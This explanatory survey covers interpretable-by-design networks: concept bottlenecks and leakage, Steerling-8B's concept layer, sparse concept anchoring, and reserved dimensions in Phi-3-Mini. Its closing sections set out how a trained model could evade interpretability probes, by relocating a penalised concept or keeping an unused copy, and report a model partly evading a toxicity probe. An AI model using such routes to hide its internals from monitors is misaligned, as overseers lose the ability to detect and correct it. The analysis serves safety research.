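Two related concepts can't both align perfectly with perpendicular axes. If their average vectors have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, the best perpendicular axes are each 15 degrees from their concept's average vector. On average, images of the first concept then score 0.97 on their own axis and 0.26 on the other.

The module replaces a batch normalisation layer in a trained network. Accuracy was on par with the original network within one more pass through the data. This is plausible because whitening and rotation are reversible, so they discard no information. Later layers can still use every axis, including the unnamed ones.

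An axis may also represent something simpler than its name. In early layers, the "airplane" axis picked out white or silver objects on blue backgrounds. Those layers could not yet recognise an aeroplane, so training put the closest feature they could detect on the axis.

### What leaks through a concept score

A concept label is usually 0 or 1, but a network's score can be any number in between. Suppose a bottleneck has the concept "has a beak", which is true of every bird and so can't distinguish species. If g gives sparrows 0.91 and gulls 0.95, f can still use the difference to tell them apart. Both predictions are correct, but the scores also contain information that the concept's name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits two 2021 papers with finding it, one in joint bottlenecks and the other in sequential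 ones. In an independent bottleneck, f can't learn such differences because it trains on the true labels.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage, in which a model passes information other than the concepts through its concept layer. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained each model. A shuffled label contains no information about its image or the correct answer, so a model that still classifies well must be leaking. In this test and a second one, an existing design called the label-free concept bottleneck leaked strongly because its output layer read the class from continuous concept scores. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

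A common leakage score, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced, compares the predicted concept ĉ with the true label c. *CBM-Bench* (2026) writes it as

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where I measures how much a concept reveals about the answer y, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about y. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a model that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A score near zero can therefore mean that the concepts play no part in the answer.

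*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats side channels as a route for leakage but notes that removing them can greatly reduce accuracy. This problem is especially severe for language models, because no list of concepts covers everything that determines the next word.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, combines a concept layer with deliberate side channels. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first had to label the training text. They built a system called Atlas in three stages:

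1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, write tags for each chunk. This gave about 14 million distinct tags.
2. They grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts.
3. They trained a smaller model to assign the concepts, then ran it on 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

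A designer who cares about only a few concepts can avoid most of this work by anchoring those with sparse labels.

To check the names, the team showed nine people the words that were unusually common in each concept's chunks. Across 100 concepts, participants judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and to be incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 concepts, people then rated possible names without knowing where each came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other participants 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72.

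This study tests whether a name fits a group of words, not whether the labels fit the text. On new chunks, Mistral rated the assigned concepts' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means "moderately present". In a smaller comparison on earlier stages of Atlas, human ratings were about 0.4 higher than Mistral's. Many training labels therefore name something that is only a minor part of the chunk.

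### An additive layer before the output

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in masked tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, not strictly from left to right. Its 32 transformer layers produce a vector h with 4,096 dimensions for each position. An ordinary model would multiply h by the output matrix. Madsen and colleagues first write it as a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

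- The known part, k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, covers the Atlas concepts. A small network head computes an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each concept, and Kᵢ is that concept's learned vector.
- The unknown part, û = Σ uⱼUⱼ, has the same form but covers 101,196 concepts without labels, which the model forms during training.
- The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is whatever remains.

The score of a possible word y is the dot product of h̄ with the word's vector W_y, so it divides in the same way:

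score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Suppose the text is "The jury reached a" and the word is "verdict". The concept "criminal trials" has activation 0.9 and a dot product of 4.0 with the word. "Formal tone" has 0.5 and 0.4, an unknown concept has 0.6 and 2.0, and the residual contributes 0.5. The score is

(0.9 × 4.0) + (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 2.0) + 0.5 = 3.6 + 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 5.5

Removing "criminal trials" and holding the other parts fixed lowers the score to 1.9. This divides the odds of "verdict" against a word the concept doesn't affect by e^3.6, or about 37.

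This is the weighted-sum reading of the LRH. Each concept has one vector, and raising its activation by a given amount always adds the same multiple of that vector. Madsen and colleagues therefore say their architecture enforces the hypothesis by construction, but it does so only in this layer. The final step of a standard language model is already linear, so any way of writing h as a sum would divide the scores exactly among the parts, even if the parts had random names.

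According to the paper's appendix, adding the residual ε back gives h̄ = h, so the layer doesn't change the output when all three parts are present. Someone who removes "criminal trials" has to keep the old residual, because recomputing it would add the removed vector back.

Knowing h also isn't enough to determine the split, because nearly 135,000 concept vectors in 4,096 dimensions can add up to the same h in countless ways. The split depends on the activations that the heads compute, so whether it means anything depends on training.

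### Four losses and a substitution

The training loss adds three terms to the usual language-modelling loss:

L = L_LM + λ₁·L_concept + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·L_indep

The concept loss compares the activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the program combines the activations at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

k_chunk = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

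If a concept has activations of 0.5 and 0.6 at two tokens and zero elsewhere, this gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.8. The loss is low when the result is near 1 for labelled concepts and near 0 for all others. The loss therefore treats unlabelled concepts as absent, although Atlas records only which concepts it found.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts. If the match were perfect and the known activations were correct, the residual would be zero. The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts to keep the unknown part from duplicating the named concepts, but covariance measures only linear overlap.

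To limit leakage, the program sometimes replaces the predicted known part with one computed from the labels, as an independent bottleneck always does in training. The probability of doing this fell from 1 to 0.5 during pretraining. In smaller test models, letting it fall to 0 did not affect language performance, but the match between concept vectors and their names stopped improving at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5. This is good evidence that the other losses alone don't keep a vector matched to its name.

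*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described a version without the residual, in which every part of the output came from known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues found that removing the residual in small models reduced accuracy on HellaSwag from about 36% to 31%. They kept the residual and randomly dropped parts of it during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

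### The cost in performance

For the scaling study, the team trained standard next-word models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each of the four combinations, they fitted a curve in which the best achievable loss falls as C^α, where C is the amount of computation. The concept layer changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 in next-word models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. They conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

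The team doubts that the steeper exponents mean models with the layer catch up as computation increases. The layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models are at an artificial disadvantage.

The paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude of computation. The small models with a concept layer used between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31, and only Steerling-8B, at 7.6 × 10²², extends the range. A fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This supports the extrapolation, but measuring how much the layer increases the loss at that size would require an eight-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept layer.

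The team instead compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Average of seven tests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
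| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling-8B is about 11% below the average of these models, which date from 2023 to early 2025. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the gap to a similar group is about 26%.

The concept layer may not be the main reason for the gap. The team traced much of a drop in MMLU scores during pretraining to a schedule that masked too many tokens, and the training text contained little mathematics or code. Mid-training on a further 150 billion tokens from a better data mixture raised MMLU by 17 points.

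### Do the concepts become clearer with scale?

Four measures of interpretability improved with more computation in both kinds of model. The table compares the values predicted from the small diffusion models with Steerling-8B's values at three stages.

| Measure | Predicted | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
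| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between vector and name, 1–5 (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |

The concept loss is weaker evidence of detection than it looks, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has about eight labels, as in the test of the Atlas annotator, giving every concept the same probability of 8/33,732 would produce a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), contains better evidence. On new text, the model had an AUC of 96.2%, which is the chance that it scores a text with a concept higher than one without it. The 2025 version had shown no improvement in this measure with scale.

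The independence loss rose by 85% during instruction tuning, ending higher than it was after pretraining. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may appear differently in instructions than in ordinary text. Larger models may separate the two parts better under the same training, but later training can undo this.

Concept contribution is the share of a word's score that comes from the known and unknown parts together:

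(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The 0.876 result does not separate named concepts from unknown ones, so in principle unknown concepts could supply nearly all of it. Because the measure uses absolute values, it can also be high when contributions cancel out. If the known part adds 10, the unknown part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 2, the measure is 20/22, or 0.91, even though the final score equals the residual.

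For the last measure, Mistral rated how well the words that a concept's vector favours match the concept's name and description. A rating of 4 means the words mostly represent the concept, "with minor noise". No pretraining loss directly rewarded this match, so the average rating of 3.73 at the end of pretraining is meaningful evidence that many names fit. But Mistral also wrote the tags and the names, so human ratings would be a more independent check.

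### Steering with the learned vectors

To steer towards a concept, the program adds a multiple of the concept's vector to the model's hidden vectors, starting at a chosen transformer layer. These layers come before the concept layer, so the effect cannot be predicted from the exact sum. The team tested 72 random concepts and had Mistral give each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

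| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Having a named vector for a concept was evidently not enough to make the earlier layers respond to it. The team therefore added short phases to mid-training in which they injected concept vectors and rewarded the model for activating the concept and using its typical words. The combined score was 1.19 with these phases and 1.09 without them, and test accuracy hardly changed. Steering after mid-training worked about as well as prompting did after pretraining, but the team reports no prompting score for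 the later model.

Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" from the output to suppress that concept made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because their dot products with the vector are negative. Subtracting only the positive contributions solved this, so even this built-in linear direction needed a nonlinear correction to have the intended effect.

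### Behind the layer and behind the names

A concept's contribution to a word is easy to compute, but the reason the concept activated is in the 32 transformer layers before it. In the example, "criminal trials" contributes 3.6 points to the sum, but this doesn't show how the network got from "jury" to that concept. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim interpretability only for specified questions about an output, not for every neuron or attention head.

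They do offer a way to trace outputs back to the prompt. The method gradually changes each prompt token's vector from the mask vector to the token's own vector and adds up the effects on the output. The mask is a sensible starting point because the model has learned to treat it as missing information. But training uses only masks and real tokens, not mixtures of the two, so the model's response to mixtures may be unreliable.

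The unknown channel brings back the problem that named concepts were meant to avoid, because people have to identify its concepts after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives clear examples, with unknown concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken Unicode characters. According to the release announcement, removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. This suggests that the residual matters little for those tests, but it does not separate the contribution of the known concepts from that of the unknown ones.

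Another objection, from a forum comment on *Steerling-8B*, is that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this, because each concept's term is part of the final score and removing it changes that score by a known amount. But a concept's name can still be misleading. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its calculated effect would be correct, but a user would still misunderstand why the model chose a word.

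Retraining a small version on shuffled concept labels would test this more directly. If concept contribution stayed as high, it could not be used to judge whether the names are right. If the labels give the vectors their meaning, the match between vectors and names should fall sharply. None of the paper's seven design tests includes this control.

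## Fixing a few concepts in advance

Steerling-8B needed labels for 33,732 concepts, but a designer may want control over only a few, such as deception. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) reserves a place in the representation space for each chosen concept and leaves the rest to training. The method uses labels for fewer than 0.1% of examples per concept, whereas a concept bottleneck normally needs every concept labelled on every example. Fraser and Wielopolski tested it on a tiny network that compresses and rebuilds colours, using "red" as a stand-in for a concept that someone might want to control or remove.

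### The terms of the loss

The encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into a vector z of four or five numbers and divides it by its length, which puts every colour on a sphere. The decoder rebuilds the colour from z, and the task loss is the squared error. A separation term keeps the colours from crowding together:

L_sep = average of (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs in the batch

The high power makes this term very local. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 contribute 0.37, and two with a cosine of 0.9 contribute less than 0.0001.

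Two further terms pull labelled examples towards a chosen place. The anchor term uses a fixed direction v, and the subspace term uses a fixed set of dimensions D:

L_anchor = 1 − z·v
L_subspace = Σ zᵢ², over the dimensions i outside D

The subspace term suits concepts that need more than one dimension, such as hue. Each of the two terms also has a repulsive version, which needs no labels because it applies to every example:

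L_anti-anchor = max(0, z·v)
L_anti-subspace = Σ zᵢ², over the dimensions i inside D

For example, suppose red's direction is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a colour is at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). If the colour has the label "red", its anchor loss is 0.4. An anti-subspace term on the first dimension adds 0.36 whether or not the colour has the label.

Fraser and Wielopolski deliberately made the labels noisy. Pure red got the label "red" 8% of the time, and orange got it about 0.8% of the time. On average, only 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label. But those examples were repeated draws from a grid of just 512 colours, so the network saw each colour about 188 times, and pure red accounted for roughly 15 of the 83 labels.

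### Suppressing red and deleting it

Suppression changes the vector while the network runs and leaves the weights alone. It removes the part of z that points along red's direction:

z′ = z − (z·v)v

Deletion permanently sets to zero all the weights that write to or read from the first dimension. The table shows how much each intervention raised the reconstruction error. The first design has only attractive terms, and the second adds repulsive terms.

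| Colour | First design, suppression | First design, deletion | With repulsion, suppression | With repulsion, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.21 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first design, deletion destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. The network had arranged the hues in a colour wheel, with red at +1 on the first dimension and its opposite, cyan, at −1. *Experiment 2.8*, one of the project's published notebooks, notes that deletion removes the whole dimension. Suppression spares cyan because the experiments apply it only to vectors on red's side of the sphere.

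Normalisation makes the damage worse. Suppose the encoder outputs (5, 0.02, −0.01, 0.03) for red before scaling. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, 0.02, −0.01, 0.03), and scaling this to length one gives about (0, 0.53, −0.27, 0.80). The tiny remaining values now determine the colour, and the same happens to cyan.

Lime and purple are at right angles to red on the colour wheel, so their first coordinate was already near zero and deleting it changed them little. Other hues would change more. On a perfect wheel, green is at (−0.5, 0.87), and deleting the first coordinate and then scaling moves it to (0, 1), which is lime's position.

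The second design empties the first dimension before moving red into it. An anti-subspace term pushes every colour off that dimension, and an anti-anchor term pushes every colour away from the direction opposite red. Both terms are strong early in training and weak later, when the anchor pulls the labelled reds into the empty space. Cyan then has a first coordinate near zero, so removing the dimension does not affect it. Fraser and Wielopolski also gave this network a fifth dimension and a second hidden layer in both the encoder and the decoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repulsion, although the geometry makes repulsion the likely cause of the difference.

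According to the notebook *Experiment 2.9.1*, deletion in the second design still raised the error for colours close to red, by 0.14 for orange and 0.12 for pink. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the deletion. Someone removing a dangerous capability may want closely related knowledge to go too, but someone removing a narrow fact would not.

### How good is the typical network?

The two values that Fraser and Wielopolski treat as theoretical bounds on the errors are expected values. Suppressed red would have an error of 0.25 if it came out as mid-grey, and the measured error of 0.28 is higher. For deletion, they assume that the output is a random colour, which gives an average error of 1/3. Red would also have an error of exactly 1/3 if it came out as black, yellow or magenta, so a close match in one network does not confirm the assumption.

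For each design, the table also shows the best of 60 networks trained from different random starting points. Fraser and Wielopolski scored each network by R², which here is the share of the variation in the colours' errors that similarity to red explains. They excluded any network that another network beat on all their criteria, then chose the one with the highest R² from the rest.

The choice of network hardly matters for suppression, where the selected network scored 0.99 and the average was 0.95 ± 0.02. It matters more for deletion, where the selected network scored 0.98, the average was 0.86 ± 0.15, and the worst network scored 0.06. Someone who trains one network this way can't know whether deletion will be selective until they try it, and the method is supposed to make this check unnecessary. Training 60 networks and picking the best is also impractical for large language models.

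Fraser has since reported a remedy in the progress notes on a Manifund funding page, *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*. According to the notes, the variation between runs disappears if the designer specifies where deleted inputs should go instead. This fits the explanation that normalisation amplifies whatever is left over.

### When to introduce the concepts

Fraser had thought a network should learn the key concepts first. Early versions of the experiment started with six primary and secondary colours, then added the other hues, and finally added darker and paler shades. In about a quarter of these runs, the colours ended up in the wrong order. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* reports better and more consistent results from training on all colours from the start and applying the extra losses only to some samples. A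 likely reason is that the network built its early connections around six colours and could not easily rearrange them later.

The data should be complete from the start, but the strength of the losses has to change during training. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed loss weights that worked in any of their experiments, so they tuned the schedules by hand while watching the colours move. Hong and colleagues also found that timing mattered for the helix, though their loss worked better after a short delay.

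### The case for transformers

In an online comment, Fraser gives reasons to expect the method to carry over to language models. Related concepts already cluster in trained networks, so mild pressure during training may be enough to put a concept in a chosen place. Normalising a transformer's vectors onto a sphere speeds up training, which Fraser takes as weak evidence that orderly representations suit the network. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a few reserved directions.

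None of this shows that a language model would keep an anchored concept in only one place. The colour network must pass all its information through four or five numbers, while a transformer has a wide residual stream and can use attention to look back at the word "red". Fraser lists this kind of bypass as an open question.

The first results come from a small transformer, with four layers and a width of 64 dimensions, that learns equations such as "red + blue = purple". The labels apply to whole equations rather than to the word "red", so the loss concentrates on the positions already closest to the anchor. Red moved to the chosen direction, and accuracy stayed about the same. Without the anti-subspace term, all the other colours moved toward the anchor too. Fraser had not yet tried to suppress or delete red in this network, and the colour experiments show that placing a concept correctly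 does not guarantee a clean deletion.

### Sixteen reserved dimensions in Phi-3-Mini

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, tested control in a real language model, Phi-3-Mini, which had already been trained. It has 3.8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a residual stream of 3,072 dimensions. Ye and Cui reserved 16 of these dimensions for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each concept has a flag made up of one to four neighbouring dimensions. The flag should have a fixed positive value when the model's reply requires knowledge of the concept, even if the word never appears, and zero otherwise.

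They fine-tuned all the weights on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text, in two stages:

1. The program writes the correct flags into the reserved dimensions at every layer, and the model learns to predict text with their help.
2. The program stops supplying the flags, and a position loss trains the model to produce them itself. The loss is the average squared difference between the reserved dimensions and their target values, and its weight rises gradually.

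From about the fifth layer onwards, the trained model set the flags reliably. Ye and Cui then overwrote them as the model generated text. When asked for a funny story with no flags forced, the model wrote about an inventor and a parrot. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. With "programming", "animals" and "dogs" all on, it wrote about a dog that learned to code. The flags could even override the question. When asked for its favourite animal with "animals" off and "food" on, the model talked about cooking.

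These example completions are striking, but Ye and Cui give no success rate. General language modelling got only slightly worse. Perplexity (the exponential of the average next-word loss) on Wikipedia text rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, to 12.04 with 64, and to 12.22 with 128.

### Why does the model use the flags?

The position loss rewards the model for writing correct flags, but the model could do this and still use its own older representations for everything else. Ye and Cui propose that training gradually removes these older representations, because the residual stream has limited room and a second copy of a concept is wasteful once the concept is reliably available in one place.

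To test this, they trained linear probes at layer 10 to detect each concept. Probes on the original model could use every dimension, while those on the fine-tuned model could use only the 3,056 unreserved ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Concept | Original model | Fine-tuned model, without the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Cats | 77.8 | 59.7 |
| Animals | 82.0 | 72.2 |
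| Food | 84.0 | 74.6 |
| Programming | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0 | 85.4 |

The five concepts with flags became harder to read from the other dimensions, with probe accuracy falling by 10.4 points on average, compared with 1.6 for finance, which has no flag. This supports the idea that the model relies less on its old representations. But much of the information remains in those dimensions. A probe trained without the flag still classifies texts as involving programming or not with 93% accuracy, so zeroing the flag would not remove the concept from the model.

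The first stage may also explain why the model uses the flags, even without any pressure to save space. The program supplies flags describing what the reply will be about while the model is still predicting it, so the ordinary next-word loss rewards the model for using them as hints. Ye and Cui describe this stage as building dependence. They report no run without it, so we can't tell how much the pressure to save space does on its own. Training also rewarded Steerling-8B for responding to a specified place, and Madsen and colleagues found that steering improved after they injected concept vectors during training.

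### A concept kept somewhere else

The main objection to training on internal structure is that a model may keep a concept in another form while the direction the designer specified looks exactly right. The leftover information in Phi-3-Mini is a mild case of this.

Suppose later layers need the value c of some concept. The network stores it as h = (c, 0), and the next layer reads the first coordinate. A designer who wants to remove the concept penalises anything a probe finds in that coordinate. Training can then move the value to the second coordinate, giving h = (0, c), and change the next layer to read it there. The penalty falls to zero because the probe no longer detects anything, but the network still uses the concept and its answers stay the same.

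An attractive loss can fail differently, by creating a copy of a feature that the network doesn't use. Suppose the network stores c in the second coordinate, and the designer rewards it for also storing c in the first. The network may learn h = (c, c) while the next layer still reads only the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate would then be perfectly accurate, but changing that coordinate would not affect the output.

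In both examples, the probe is no longer an independent check, because training has optimised what it measures. Critics sometimes call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because it may make the tools useless for finding out what a model is doing just when people need them.

### Working with gradient descent

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* defends using interpretability during training, provided that designers do not work against gradient descent. If the model is learning a concept from the data, blocking one way of representing it will eventually fail because training will produce another.

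Goodfire gives the example of a set of maths solutions written in pirate speak. A model trained on them gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. A designer can divide each update to the model into labelled parts and try to remove the pirate part by projecting that direction out of the gradient. According to Goodfire, the model still learns the style another way. Goodfire says other algorithms let designers choose what a model learns from an example, but the essay does not explain how they work.

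Goodfire's essay is more specific about reducing hallucinations. A probe supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, but it runs on a frozen copy of the model. The model in training writes a text, and the probe reads the frozen copy's representations of that text. The trained model therefore can't increase its reward by changing its own representations unless its text changes too. Goodfire reports that the method held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own representations, but the essay gives no figures for either result. The model could also still learn to write false text that the frozen copy doesn't recognise as false.

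*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that the training method matters. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour some responses over others, the probe could still detect toxicity. But penalising the probe's score during fine-tuning on toxic text reduced the rise in toxicity only modestly and did no better than the baselines, and the model still partly evaded the probe. The paper suggests that preference training encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish good responses from bad ones. Toxicity is easy to see in the output, however, so these results are only weak evidence about deception, where the internal signal would matter most.

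Critics doubt that choosing among the parts of an update avoids the problem. It would work if the designer could identify every part and interpret it correctly. If the list is incomplete, blocking the known parts shifts learning to those the designer has missed or misunderstood. A probe's success so far is also weak evidence that it will keep working, since a more capable model, or the same model with more training, might learn to evade it.

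To address the worry about losing an independent check, Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools in training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while a final test can use slower and more thorough ones. The test is independent only to the extent that the two sets of tools differ. If all of them assume that concepts are directions, a model that represents something in another way could pass every test. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and calls all such solutions hypothetical for now.

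### Which losses the objection reaches

The risk that a model will hide a concept is greatest when a loss penalises one that the task needs. The model can then reduce the penalty and still use the concept by representing it where the probe doesn't detect it. Penalising a deception probe and projecting out the pirate direction are both examples.

An anchor or a position loss trains the model to represent the concept in a certain place, so it doesn't reward hiding the concept. Fraser makes this argument in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of the colour experiments, writing that the method "adds no gradient signal against representing any concept". This is a good answer to the objection that the method encourages concealment. However, the model could still keep a second copy of the concept and use that one, and this is the failure that matters if someone later relies on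 deletion.

The answer fits the design with repulsion less well. The anti-subspace term pushes every example off red's dimension, including the 92% of pure reds that have no label. The colour network cannot distinguish a labelled red from an unlabelled one, so it has to represent them the same way. A language model might be able to distinguish labelled passages from unlabelled ones. If the labelled passages about some concept all came from one kind of source, the model could put those passages on the reserved axis and represent the same concept elsewhere in all other text, and a test on similar labelled passages would miss this.

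Some losses fix a general shape, such as an even spread of points or a straight path. They don't target a specific concept, so they don't reward the model for hiding one. However, the measures they optimize also stop being independent evidence.

A designer who reserves dimensions for a named concept needs to test the model on something the loss did not reward. The designer can use a new probe that has no access to the reserved dimensions, as in Ye and Cui's experiment, or delete those dimensions and then briefly retrain the model on the concept. If the ability returns after a few examples, the model had probably kept much of it elsewhere. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that deletion may leave traces that help someone recover what was removed.
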